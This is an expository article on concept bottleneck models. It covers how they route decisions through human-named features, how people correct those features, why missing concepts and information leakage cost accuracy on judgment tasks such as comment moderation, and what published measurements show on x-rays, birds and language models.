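# Concept bottleneck models and the cost of forcing judgments through features

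## What a concept bottleneck model is and how it can lose a judgment

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine learning model that first predicts a set of features, called concepts, and then computes its decision only from those predictions. People name the concepts in advance, such as "bone spur" in a knee x-ray or "obscene language" in an online comment. The bottleneck is the narrow layer of concept values that all information must pass through. A person can read the concept values behind any decision, overwrite one that looks wrong, and recompute the decision.

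*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its name and standard form, but the idea is older. Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, matched photographs of faces by comparing 65 describable traits. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, used 85 attributes to recognise animals without any training images of the target species. Neural networks that go straight from pixels to answer soon became more accurate than these systems. Concept bottleneck models returned when researchers wanted both the strength of those networks and a step that people could check. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 papers, over 80% of them on images alone.

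Most of that work concerns questions of fact, such as which bird is in the picture. Developers now use the same structure for questions of judgment. In *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025) had a language model score how well each adjective in a list chosen by social scientists fits a social media post, then trained a small classifier to detect hate speech from the scores. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) describes what it calls typed decision models, in which a language model answers a fixed set of questions about a case and a rule turns the answers into an action, such as allowing or blocking a software agent's next step. The paper counts these as CBMs too, with the questions as the concepts.

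### The two parts and how to train them

The concept encoder g maps an input x to k concept values. The label predictor f maps those values to the decision ŷ, so the whole model is ŷ = f(g(x)). Task accuracy is how often ŷ is right, and concept accuracy is how often the values g(x) are right. The encoder is usually a large neural network that nobody can interpret, while the label predictor is usually small, often a weighted sum, so that people can understand how it reaches a decision from the concept values.

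This is a bottleneck because f receives no other input. A network can also predict concepts alongside its decision without using them, but then changing a concept does not change the decision. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) call a model interpretable by design only if its readable components lie on the path of the computation, so that changing one changes the output.

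Each training example needs an input x, people's labels c for the concepts, and the correct decision y. Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes. In the table, L_Y is the penalty for a wrong decision, and L_C is the penalty for wrong concept values, added up over the k concepts. The sums in the table are over the training examples.

| Scheme | What training minimises | Input to f during training |
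| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | Σ L_C(g(x), c) for g; separately, Σ L_Y(f(c), y) for f | People's concept labels |
| Sequential | Σ L_C(g(x), c) for g; afterwards, Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y) for f | Predictions of the finished encoder |
| Joint | Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)] for f and g together | Predictions of an encoder that is still changing |

Independent training fits f only to correct concepts. In use, f receives imperfect concepts from the encoder g, which lowers accuracy somewhat, but f works well when a person corrects them. With sequential training, f can adapt to the encoder's errors, for example by giving little weight to a concept that g often gets wrong. In joint training, the penalty for wrong decisions also changes the encoder.

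The weight λ sets how heavily training penalizes a wrong concept relative to a wrong decision. As λ approaches zero, joint training becomes ordinary training that ignores concepts, and as λ grows very large, it approaches the sequential scheme. Koh and colleagues chose λ = 1 for knee x-rays and λ = 0.01 for birds. When they tried 0.01 on the x-rays, the concept values matched the named concepts so poorly that substituting the true values made the predictions slightly worse. A "bone spur" value learned this way can carry information about the decision that is unrelated to bone spurs, which researchers call leakage.

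### Correcting a concept

An intervention replaces a predicted concept value with a corrected one and recomputes the decision. Suppose a moderation model has three concepts (insult, friendly banter, threat) and its label predictor computes the score

−2 + 4 × insult − 4 × banter + 5 × threat,

which a logistic function converts into a probability that the comment breaks the rules. For the comment "Nice parking, you absolute clown. See you Sunday?" the encoder outputs 0.9 for insult, 0.2 for banter and 0.05 for threat. The score is 1.05 and the probability 0.74, so the model flags the comment. A moderator looks at the three values, recognises two friends teasing each other, and sets banter to 1. The score drops to −2.15 and the probability to 0.10, and the comment stays up. Nobody had to retrain anything, and the other two values stayed where they were.

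Koh and colleagues could enter true values directly into their x-ray model, whose concepts are grades on a scale. But in the sequential and joint versions of their bird model, f takes raw scores with no fixed maximum or minimum, so they set a concept to the 95th percentile of its scores in the training data to mark it present and to the 5th to mark it absent. They also corrected related concepts together, since saying that a wing is red implies that it is not black.

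The correction changes a number inside the model and implies nothing about causes in the world. In an example from Koh and colleagues, swelling might accompany severe arthritis without causing it, but correcting the swelling value would still improve the predicted grade.

Some designers add a side channel, a path by which information from the input reaches the label predictor f without passing through the named concepts. This can make up for a poor list of concepts, but it makes corrections less reliable, because the moderator can set banter to 1 while the side channel still passes the word "clown" to f.

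### When the answer is a verdict

A normative task is one whose answer is a judgment of what is permitted, wrong, fair or better. Koh and colleagues use "normatively defined" in almost the opposite sense, for tasks where a professional standard already spells out the answer in terms of concepts, as radiologists' criteria do for arthritis. They recommend CBMs for such tasks. Moderators often apply a comment policy by holistic judgment, meaning they reach a verdict on the whole case without first scoring its features separately, even when the written policy looks like such a standard.

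This changes what accuracy means. A bird's species doesn't depend on what annotators wrote down, so a model can be right where most of them are wrong. Whether a comment is rude can usually be checked only against people's judgments, so a score of 90% means 90% agreement with those judgments.

People also disagree with one another, which limits how often a model can agree with them. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, collected 20 verdicts on every item and kept the share of people who saw a violation, whereas many large datasets keep only a handful of labels per item. If a share p of people call a comment a violation, a model that gives one fixed answer agrees with a randomly chosen person at most max(p, 1 − p) of the time. If people are unanimous on 80 of 100 comments and split 12 to 8 on the other 20, no model can agree with individual people more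 than 92% of the time (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92), but a model can still match the majority on all 100. Readers therefore need to know whether an agreement figure refers to individual people or to the majority, and neither figure shows whether the majority judged well.

Besides agreement, one may want auditability from such a system, which is how well an outsider can establish the grounds for its decisions and find the faulty ones. A CBM gives the auditor the concept values in each case and a rule that combines them. Knab and colleagues point out that this lets a developer tell whether an error comes from a badly detected concept or from a bad rule for combining good concepts. This works only if the displayed values are what actually determine the decisions. To test this, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) ran two checks on bird-recognition models in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck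 Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. They tried to reconstruct each model's decisions from its displayed concept scores alone, and they blurred a part of the bird to see whether the score for that part changed.

### One hundred comments

A small invented example shows where a CBM can lose verdicts. People judge 100 comments, and the majority verdict on each counts as the right answer.

| Number of comments | Insult | Friendly banter | Veiled threat | People's verdict |
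| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | yes | no | no | violation |
| 10 | yes | yes | no | allowed |
| 5 | no | no | yes | violation |
| 55 | no | no | no | allowed |

Although the numbers are made up, the two awkward groups are real. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), a study of commercial moderation tools, notes that explicit vocabulary does not always amount to hate speech and that some hate speech contains no explicit language.

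Suppose a model has only one concept, "insult", and treats every insult as a violation. It matches 85 of the 100 verdicts, those on the 30 plain insults and the 55 harmless comments. It wrongly flags the 10 cases of banter and misses the 5 threats. The model matches 95 verdicts once "banter" is added as an exception, and all 100 once "threat" is added too.

The 15 lost verdicts come from missing concepts, and better training could not have prevented them. Any two comments with the same concept values get the same decision. A rule can get at most 30 of the 40 comments marked "insult" right, and at most 55 of the other 60, so no rule based on that list of concepts can get more than 85 right. Correcting the insult values cannot raise this limit either. Researchers call this problem concept incompleteness. It violates an assumption stated by Knab and colleagues, that once the concepts are known,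 the input holds no further information about the answer. This is a strong assumption for judgments about people. In 2009, Kumar and colleagues suspected that many visual cues to a person's identity cannot be put into words, at least not concisely, and built a second set of classifiers that compared faces with reference faces instead.

A complete list of concepts can still fail if the rule for combining them is too simple. Many written policies have the form "if any of the following is present, remove the comment", which leaves no room for exceptions. Even with perfect values for all three concepts, such a rule can use "insult" and "threat" but cannot use "banter", so it stops at 90. The weighted sum in the moderator's example does better because a negative weight can express an exception, but weighted sums can fail too. Suppose the concepts are "hostile words" and "irony". Sincere hostile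 words and ironic warm praise are both attacks, while sincere praise and ironic abuse between friends are both fine. No choice of two weights and a threshold gets all four combinations right. If the score is below the threshold when neither concept is present, and either concept alone raises it above, then both together must also put it above. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025) lists such either-or patterns, along with counting, among the tasks on which linear label predictors can fail. A more flexible f can handle them, but the auditor then has a harder rule to read.

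So far the concept values have been correct. If the insult detector instead errs at random on 10% of comments, the insult-only rule gets wrong, on average, 8.5 of the 85 verdicts it had matched and gets right, by chance, 1.5 of the 15 it had missed. Its total falls from 85 to 78. The full three-concept rule, with the same faulty detector and the other two concepts correct, falls from 100 to 91.5. On average, it misjudges 3 of the 30 insults and 5.5 of the 55 harmless comments. It still judges the banter and the threats correctly because the other concepts determine those verdicts.

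Detection errors add up as the list of features grows. One test task built by Skirzyński and colleagues is checking a completed Sudoku grid, which is valid only if 27 conditions all hold. If each detector errs independently at rate ε, the chance of rejecting a valid grid is 1 − (1 − ε)^27, which is 24% when ε is 1% and 56% when it is 3%. A policy with 27 prohibited features has the same structure, since a harmless comment stays up only if no detector fires.

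Random errors are also easier to handle than systematic ones. Suppose the insult detector fails only on the 10 comments that are banter. Its concept accuracy is still 90%, but the insult-only rule now matches 95 verdicts instead of 78. Joint training with a small λ rewards making the concept less true to its name when the decisions then agree better with people's.

If someone knows the true concept values, correcting every concept by hand shows which errors come from wrongly detected concepts and which from missing ones. Skirzyński and colleagues ran this test on drawings of fictional robots, whose type follows from their body parts by a known rule. With the right list of concepts, a standard CBM classified 84.5% of the robots correctly, and 92.0% after the researchers corrected every value, so detection errors accounted for the 7.5-point difference. With a list that left out some foot shapes,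 the model reached only 85.7% after full correction. Almost all of the shortfall came from robots whose feet the list could not describe. The corrected model classified 77% of those robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others.

Hand correction does not help when the people labelling concepts answer a different question from the people giving verdicts. Suppose the people who label "insult" never see the comment policy. Asked only whether a comment contains an insult, they also mark 8 of the 55 harmless comments, blunt remarks that nobody applying the policy would remove. An encoder trained on their labels can reproduce them perfectly, and the full rule still drops from 100 to 92. Concept accuracy is 100% because the test labels come from the same question, and the same labellers would give the same answers if they intervened. Balagopalan and colleagues distinguish descriptive labels,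 which they compute from people's reports of features, from normative labels, which people give when asked directly whether a rule is broken. They found more violations with the descriptive labels. To find the loss in this example, someone would have to ask people with the policy in front of them the same insult question and compare the two sets of answers.

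## The case that the bottleneck costs little

The invented comments show how a bottleneck can lose verdicts, but not how many it loses on a real task. Some researchers expect very few, at least where experts already reason with named features, as radiologists do when they grade arthritic knees. A model limited to the same features leaves out little that a radiologist would use, and the radiologist can correct any feature the model gets wrong.

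Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the general version of this argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that people mostly assume a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability and seldom measure it. She cites a chart from DARPA, a US military research agency, that shows accuracy falling as models become easier to explain but doesn't plot any data. She finds that simple models often do about as well as neural networks when the inputs are already meaningful variables, such as age or number of past offences, and the data has been prepared carefully. For example, on records from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted whether a person would be arrested again within two years about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk score with a secret formula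 that US courts use.

Rudin expects this to happen often, because many models usually fit a dataset almost equally well, and a large set of good models probably includes one that people can read. A readable model also lets its developers notice mistakes in the data and fix them before the next round of training, which can make the final model more accurate. She grants that finding such a model may take more computing and more expert time.

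The burden of proof is therefore on anyone who says the bottleneck hurts performance, but only measurement can settle the question for a given task. With pictures and text, a concept encoder first has to find the meaningful variables in the pixels or words.

### X-rays and birds

Koh and colleagues measured the bottleneck's effect on prediction error in two tasks whose datasets already included practitioners' features. One dataset has 36,369 knee x-ray examples, each with a severity grade from 0 to 3 and ten features that radiologists scored, such as joint narrowing and calcification. The other has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. In the table, the x-ray error is the root mean squared error in grades, and the bird error is the share of photographs given the wrong species.

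| Model | X-ray error | Bird error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent CBM | 0.435 | 0.240 |
| Sequential CBM | 0.418 | 0.243 |
| Joint CBM | 0.418 | 0.199 |
| Standard network, no concept labels | 0.441 | 0.175 |
| Opaque network that also learns to predict the concepts | 0.425 | 0.162 |

The joint CBM did slightly better than the standard network on x-rays and slightly worse on birds. The independent and sequential CBMs made over a third more mistakes than the standard network on birds.

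The network in the last row was trained on the same concept labels as the CBMs but did not have to make its predictions from them, so comparing it with the CBMs isolates the bottleneck's effect on accuracy. On x-rays its error was 0.425, too close to the CBM's 0.418 to count as a difference given how much results varied between training runs. Most of the CBM's lead over the standard network therefore seems to come from the extra labels. On birds, even the best CBM, the joint one, was 3.7 percentage points less accurate than the network in the last row.

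CBMs had other advantages. With a quarter of the x-ray data, the sequential CBM did about as well as the standard network did with all of it. Koh and colleagues explain part of this with a simplified case in which every relationship is linear. Let d be the number of input dimensions and k the number of concepts, and let σ_C² and σ_Y² be the noise in the concept labels and in the answers. Excess error means error beyond what the noise makes unavoidable. As the dataset grows,

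excess error of independent CBM / excess error of standard model ≤ ((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

With 1,000 input dimensions, ten concepts, and concept labels a tenth as noisy as the answers, the bound is 0.10. If the concept labels are as noisy as the answers, it rises to about 0.5. Concepts therefore help most when there are few of them and people label them more reliably than the answer. The bound is derived for the case where the answer depends on the input only through the listed concepts, so it doesn't include any loss from a missing concept.

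The CBMs were also more accurate than a standard network when the image backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto one kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, and the joint CBM misclassified 48.2%. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so the concept encoder was trained on that attribute against many backgrounds and was less likely to rely on any one of them. The researchers don't expect every list of concepts to have this benefit.

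Training an opaque network and looking for the concepts inside it afterwards was less accurate than using a CBM. A simple classifier applied to the standard network's internal values got 9% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 3% for the CBMs.

### Corrections in simulation

The second half of the case is that people can correct a CBM's mistakes. Koh and colleagues simulated this with a program that replaced predicted concept values with the recorded ones. On x-rays, correcting just two concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, a much larger change than any difference between the models in the table. Accuracy on birds also rose substantially, but only after the program corrected several groups of attributes, partly because it chose the groups at random.

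On x-rays, the independent CBM was the least accurate of the three before any correction and the most accurate once the program had replaced all ten values. The researchers also tried replacing the small neural network that served as label predictor with a linear one, the kind an auditor would find easiest to read. Accuracy before correction hardly changed, but corrections helped less, and the researchers could not say why.

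The recorded x-ray features came mostly from a single radiologist. Koh and colleagues take this as a hint that one radiologist working with the model might outperform either alone, but they say studies with people are needed to show it. The bird simulation assumed that whoever corrects a concept is never wrong.

### Concepts that machines propose

Koh and colleagues needed concept labels for every training example, which few fields have. Two designs from 2023 reduced or removed this need. A post-hoc CBM adds a concept layer to an already trained network, which takes far fewer labels. A label-free CBM uses a language model to list the features of each class from its name alone. A vision-language model then replaces the human annotators by scoring how well each listed feature fits an image.

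The accuracy of these models depends heavily on the set-up. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) lists 58.8% for the post-hoc design and 58.6% for the label-free one on the bird dataset. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) lists 74.3% for the same label-free method. A fair estimate of the accuracy lost to the bottleneck requires comparing a CBM with an opaque model that uses the same image encoder.

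Tapli and colleagues made that comparison. They also added a nonlinear step to the concept encoder, because in many recent CBMs both stages are linear and collapse into a single linear classifier that can ignore what the concepts mean. To win back accuracy they used distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher. The teacher was an opaque linear classifier on the same image encoder. The CBM's label predictor was the student, and its training minimised

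α × (penalty for wrong answers and for large weights) + β × (distance from the teacher's scores).

The teacher's scores cover every class, so they carry information that a bare label lacks, for example that a photograph of a wolf looks far more like a husky than like a teapot. With an older encoder, distillation raised accuracy on 100 kinds of animals and objects from 82.3% to 85.5%, against 91.3% for the teacher. On 365 kinds of scene it raised accuracy from 33.6% to 35.4%, against 47.3%. Better components closed most of the remaining gap on the animals and objects:

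| Task | Image encoder | Model that matches phrases to images | Opaque model | Distilled CBM | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scenes | ResNet-50 | SAIL | 47.33% | 35.44% | 11.89 |
| Animals and objects | ResNet-50 | SAIL | 91.30% | 85.47% | 5.83 |
| Animals and objects | ResNet-50 | SigLIP | 91.30% | 90.12% | 1.18 |
| Animals and objects | Perception Encoder | SigLIP | 96.56% | 96.14% | 0.42 |

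A gap of 0.42 points is about the strongest support this view could get, although Tapli and colleagues say their distilled models still need to be checked for leakage. The scene results are less encouraging. A room is a waiting room partly because of its arrangement and purpose, which a list of visible features may capture poorly.

Concepts from a language model can also be wrong, or absent from the particular image. Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, use an object detector to look for each proposed feature and keep only detections above a confidence threshold. They set the threshold so that three average losses stay below chosen limits. The losses measure whether the selected concepts are specific to the class, cover it well and avoid repetition. The filter is useful, but none of the three losses involves a person directly checking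 that the feature is in the image.

Cagliyan and colleagues drop the fixed list of concepts. A model writes several captions for each image, a program removes any class names, and a text classifier predicts the class from the captions alone. This method reached 76.9% accuracy on the birds, about ten points below the most accurate CBM in their comparison. Captions can mention things nobody thought to list, which would matter for comments.

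Other recent work reduces the number of concepts. Automatically built CBMs often have thousands, too many for anyone to check. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a large pool of unnamed features that a sparse autoencoder has found inside a frozen encoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network that splits internal representations into many separately active parts. The method also trains an opaque teacher on the encoder, then builds a small model by adding one feature per round. Each round takes the examples where the small model's output is furthest from the teacher's and finds the parts of the input that influence the teacher's output much more than the small model's. From the features active in those parts, it adds the one that best accounts for the remaining difference between the outputs. An automated system names the features only after the selection is complete.

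The resulting model matched its teacher on most of six image datasets, came within two points on two others and did better than the teacher on flowers. On text, about 94 features were enough to sort news stories by topic with 90.4% accuracy, 0.2 points below the teacher, and 100 features matched the teacher at labelling sentences in medical abstracts.

These numbers are the strongest current evidence that a short bottleneck need not reduce accuracy, but they are weaker evidence about concepts that people have named. To test the text features, Stammer and colleagues had one language model describe each feature and another predict, from the description alone, how active the feature would be in new documents. The correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.47 for the news features and 0.53 for the medical ones. Someone who reads the descriptions learns something about what drives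 the decision, but a lot remains unexplained. The small model will also reproduce any shortcut the teacher relies on.

### A language model with a concept layer

In February 2026, Guide Labs released the weights of *Steerling-8B*, an eight-billion-parameter language model with a built-in concept layer. The company also runs an instruction-tuned version on its own platform.

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes the design. Just before the model chooses a word, the concept layer splits its internal state h into three parts,

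h = k + u + ε,

where k is a weighted sum of about 33,000 labelled concepts, u is a weighted sum of about 100,000 features that the model discovered during training, and ε is whatever is left over. The last step is linear, so the score of every candidate word is exactly the sum of the contributions from these parts. Machines produced the concept labels, but they seem to be good ones. In a blind test, people rated how well different labels fitted a set of words typical of a concept, and gave the machine's labels 3.98 out of 5 on average and labels written by people 3.50.

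Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks of common sense, knowledge and mathematics. The older open models LLaMA2 7B and LLaMA3 8B averaged 48.2% and 60.0%, and OLMo 2 7B averaged 67.3%. All three used at least twice as much computing power in training, so these scores cannot separate the effect of the concept layer from the effect of less training. Guide Labs therefore trained small models of the same design with and without the layer, using several amounts of computing power. It found a small shift in how performance improves with computing power and no penalty that grew with scale. The concept layer takes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with a ten-million-parameter core but only 4% in Steerling-8B, so results from very small models exaggerate how much the layer reduces performance.

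Steerling-8B is not a strict CBM, however, because both u and ε are side channels. The company reports that concepts account for 87.6% of the contributions to the model's word scores, but this figure includes discovered features as well as labelled ones. When the company trained a smaller model without ε, accuracy on a common-sense test levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% when ε was included, and the company kept ε. A model that could use only the 33,000 labelled concepts would presumably lose more accuracy.

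Adjusting a model's concepts gives some control over its output, but the control is imperfect. Guide Labs used a language model to rate generated text from 0 to 2 on how strongly a chosen concept appeared and on how good the text was. Boosting the concept inside the finished model scored 1.25 for concept strength and 1.06 for quality. Asking for the concept in the prompt, which was tested on an earlier version of the model, scored 0.91 for concept strength and 1.59 for quality.

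### From grades and species to verdicts

The founding experiments used targets that suit a bottleneck unusually well. Radiologists assign the knee grade by looking at the features on the list, so the list is unlikely to omit much that matters. Those features also partly define the correct grade, so correcting one should greatly reduce error.

The bird dataset had a different advantage. The original attribute labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with the majority label for each species. If more than half of the crows had black wings on record, every crow got black wings. The cleaned labels describe the species, not the individual photograph, so a correct set of values identifies the species unless two species share all 112. The equivalent in moderation would be to mark every removed comment as an insult because most removed comments contain one. Veiled threats would then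 count as insults, and the insult label would already include the decision to remove the comment.

Even so, the independent and sequential CBMs misclassified about 24% of the birds. The joint CBM closed almost two thirds of the gap between the independent model and the standard network because it can reshape its concepts, which risks leakage. Its concept error was 3.1%, slightly lower than the 3.4% of the other two, so no one could detect the reshaping from that number alone.

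The newer results concern objects, scenes, skin lesions and news topics, where there is usually a right label that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Rudin's example also has such a label, because records show whether a later arrest occurred. Distillation cannot make up for a missing concept. With "insult" as the only concept, a model can still get at most 85 of the hundred invented verdicts right, however good the teacher is. The method of Stammer and colleagues could do better, because it might detect that friendly banter affects the teacher's verdicts and add a feature for it. That requires the pool to contain such a feature and someone to recognise what it represents.

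Disagreement between people somewhat supports this view, since it limits how far an opaque model can outperform a bottleneck model. But people also disagree about concept labels. If they disagree about what counts as an insult as much as about what to remove, the benefit of labelling concepts is much smaller under the formula above.

Some rules are like knee grades in that a few concepts settle the case. If a marketplace forbids listings that offer prescription drugs without a pharmacy licence, the decision depends on whether the listing offers prescription drugs and whether the seller has a licence. A CBM with those two concepts should lose almost no accuracy, and a moderator who corrects one of them will usually correct the decision. A rule against demeaning comments is harder. A developer could add "demeaning" to the list of concepts, and the model would again lose very little accuracy,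 but only because that concept is almost the same as the verdict. An auditor would see that the model removed a comment for being demeaning, but not what made it demeaning.

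## The case that the cost is real or hidden

If a list of concepts omits something relevant to the decision, the model must either make mistakes that an opaque network would avoid or get the missing information by some other route. The mistakes show up in the test results, but the other route keeps those results good even though the concept values are no longer the real basis for the decision. Researchers who make this argument are therefore not reassured by a small accuracy gap until they know how the model closed it.

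### How much a list leaves out

Information theory gives incompleteness an exact form. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the decision Y in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. H(Y|C) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the true concepts C, and H(Y|X,C) is what remains for someone who has also seen the input X. A list is incomplete if

I(Y;X|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|X,C)

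is above 0, because the input then still says something about the decision to a person who knows every concept. Disagreement between people does not make a list incomplete by itself. If all comments with the same concept values divide people 12 to 8, that uncertainty appears in both terms and cancels.

In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) turn this into a completeness score, I(Y;C) / I(Y;C,X), the share of the obtainable information about the decision that the concepts hold. The table gives both quantities for the hundred invented comments, where the whole comment determines the verdict.

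| Concepts on the list | Best possible accuracy | Missing information, I(Y;X\|C) | Completeness score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insult | 85% | 0.57 bits | 0.39 |
| Insult, banter | 95% | 0.25 bits | 0.73 |
| Insult, banter, threat | 100% | 0 bits | 1 |

The accuracy looks healthier than the score because a model that allowed every comment would already match 65 of the 100 verdicts.

On real data, researchers have to estimate these quantities by training models. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that concept sets are normally incomplete. Labelling is expensive, and people can't say in advance which concepts a future task will need. Concept lists written by language models don't solve the problem, since models that use them still tend to perform worse than opaque networks. Some of that gap could come from badly detected concepts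 rather than missing ones, but probably not all of it.

### How 0.62 can carry a signal

Most concept encoders pass on a probability, not a plain yes or no. Suppose a moderation model has the single concept "insult", and its encoder outputs 0.62 for the 30 plain insults, 0.60 for the 10 insults between friends and 0.10 for the other 60 comments. With a cut-off at 0.5 all these values are right, so concept accuracy is 100%. On a screen that rounds to one decimal place, 0.62 and 0.60 look the same. But the label predictor can compute the score

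200 × insult − 122,

which is 2 for a plain insult and −2 for banter. The logistic function turns these into probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 that the comment breaks the rules. The model now matches 95 of the 100 verdicts, although a true yes or no for "insult" supports at most 85.

Joint training finds codes like this because they lower the total penalty. Lowering the value for banter from 0.62 to 0.60 raises the usual logarithmic penalty for the concept by about 0.03, or 0.0003 after multiplying by a λ of 0.01, while the penalty for the decision falls from 2.1 to 0.1 on each of those ten comments.

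Problems start when someone intervenes. A moderator reads one of the ten comments, agrees that it contains an insult and confirms the concept by setting it to 1. The score jumps to 78 and the model wrongly flags a comment it had correctly left unflagged, even though the moderator did not change the meaning of the concept value.

With several concepts, the code doesn't need such a suspiciously large weight. Havasi and colleagues give the example of an animal classifier whose concepts, "fur" and "tail", cannot separate cats from dogs. The encoder gives "fur" a slightly higher probability than "tail" for cats and a slightly lower one for dogs, so the label predictor can tell them apart by comparing the two probabilities.

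Espinosa Zarlenga separates two kinds of leakage. Let Cᵢ be the true value of concept i and Ĉᵢ the encoder's representation of it. Task leakage means that the representation carries more information about the decision than the true concept does, I(Ĉᵢ;Y) > I(Cᵢ;Y). In the example, the insult value carries 0.69 bits about the verdict, while a true yes or no carries only 0.36. Leakage between concepts means that the representation of one concept carries more information about another concept than the first concept's true value does, I(Ĉᵢ;Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ). If "banter" were also on the list, the difference between insult values of 0.60 and 0.62 would reveal its value, and the insult value would still contain that information after a moderator corrected the banter value.

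### The first tests

Evidence that this happens in trained models came within a year of the paper by Koh and colleagues. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models on the same knee x-rays with only one of the ten concepts at a time. A single concept should predict the severity grade poorly. For comparison, they used a label predictor that received the true value of that concept. The table gives the root mean squared error in grades.

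| Model | One concept, lowest to highest error | All ten concepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint CBM | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential CBM | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent CBM | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Label predictor with true concept values | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model did almost as well with one concept as with ten. Its lowest error with a single concept was 0.44, although the best error possible from that concept's true value was 0.80. These results used λ = 1, the setting Koh and colleagues chose for these x-rays, so they do not depend on an unusually weak concept penalty. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only scheme that works as intended.

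They also traced which pixels influenced each concept in the bird models. "Wing pattern" depended on the whole bird, and "leg colour" did not depend on the legs, even in the independent model. This evidence is weaker because the researchers suspect their tracing methods may not suit concept models.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage also occurs without joint training, even though only joint training rewards the encoder for helping with the decision. Their task was to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true concept values were always "no" and a predictor using them could do no better than chance. They trained the encoder first, without reference to the task, and then trained a label predictor on the encoder's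 probabilities. The label predictor reached 69% accuracy.

The encoder's probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between 4s and everything else. A 9 may look more like a 4 than a 0 does, and a flexible label predictor can use such differences. The researchers got a similar result with meaningless concepts defined by random cuts through the space of images, and the leakage grew with the number of concepts.

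In a second experiment the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, and the concept list included only two of them. The measure was AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A network given the two true concept values reached 0.875. The joint CBM with the same two concepts reached 0.999, so it had recovered nearly everything about the third. Each of its two concept values could predict the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75. Mahinpei and colleagues then gave the model a spare, unlabelled value to hold the missing concept. Training did not reliably put the concept there, and the named values still leaked. A method that makes the concept representations uncorrelated did not stop leakage either, since uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

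One remedy for leakage is to round each probability to yes or no before passing it to the label predictor. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts gave no information about the answer. The model was highly accurate with probabilities, which only leakage could explain, but its accuracy fell to about 50% with rounded values, as expected without leakage. Rounding greatly reduces leakage but does not always eliminate it. Twenty yes-or-no values can still distinguish about a million kinds of input, and Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about the digits.

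Rounding also lowers accuracy. Havasi and colleagues attribute the loss partly to missing concepts and partly to encoders that predict each concept separately. Such an encoder can assign a substantial probability to both "fur" and "scales", although no animal on the list has both. The label predictor can learn to account for this only if it receives the probabilities rather than rounded values. Their fix is an encoder that predicts the concepts one after another, using the earlier predictions to make each new one.

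### Measuring leakage

The first tests used tasks where researchers knew that the concepts could not support the accuracy they observed. More recently, researchers have looked for measures that apply to any concept model.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as

I(Y;Ĉ|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C),

the information about the decision that the encoder's values add for someone who already knows the true concepts. In the example with 0.60 and 0.62 it is 0.57 − 0.25 = 0.32 bits. To estimate it, they train one classifier to predict the decision from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts together with the encoder's values. The difference between their average logarithmic penalties is the estimate.

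They tried this on artificial data with 30 known levels of leakage. The estimate generally followed the true level, but how closely depended on the classifier. Boosted decision trees were the most reliable, while some other classifiers gave negative estimates, which are impossible for leakage. In a preliminary run with trained joint models, leakage fell as λ rose, as expected if the penalty for wrong concepts limits leakage. All the data in the study was artificial, so it is unclear how well the measure would work on real data such as comments with a few noisy labels each.

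Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, point out that a model can score well on ordinary concept accuracy without detecting any concepts. If only 5 of 100 concepts are present in a typical image, a model that marks every concept absent is 95% accurate. Their measure, also called Clarity, combines how few concepts the model uses for each image, what share of those are present, and how accurate the final decisions are. Among the models they compared, those with high task accuracy often had low precision, meaning that many of the concepts they used were not in the image. In a user study, Clarity followed people's trust more closely than standard measures did.

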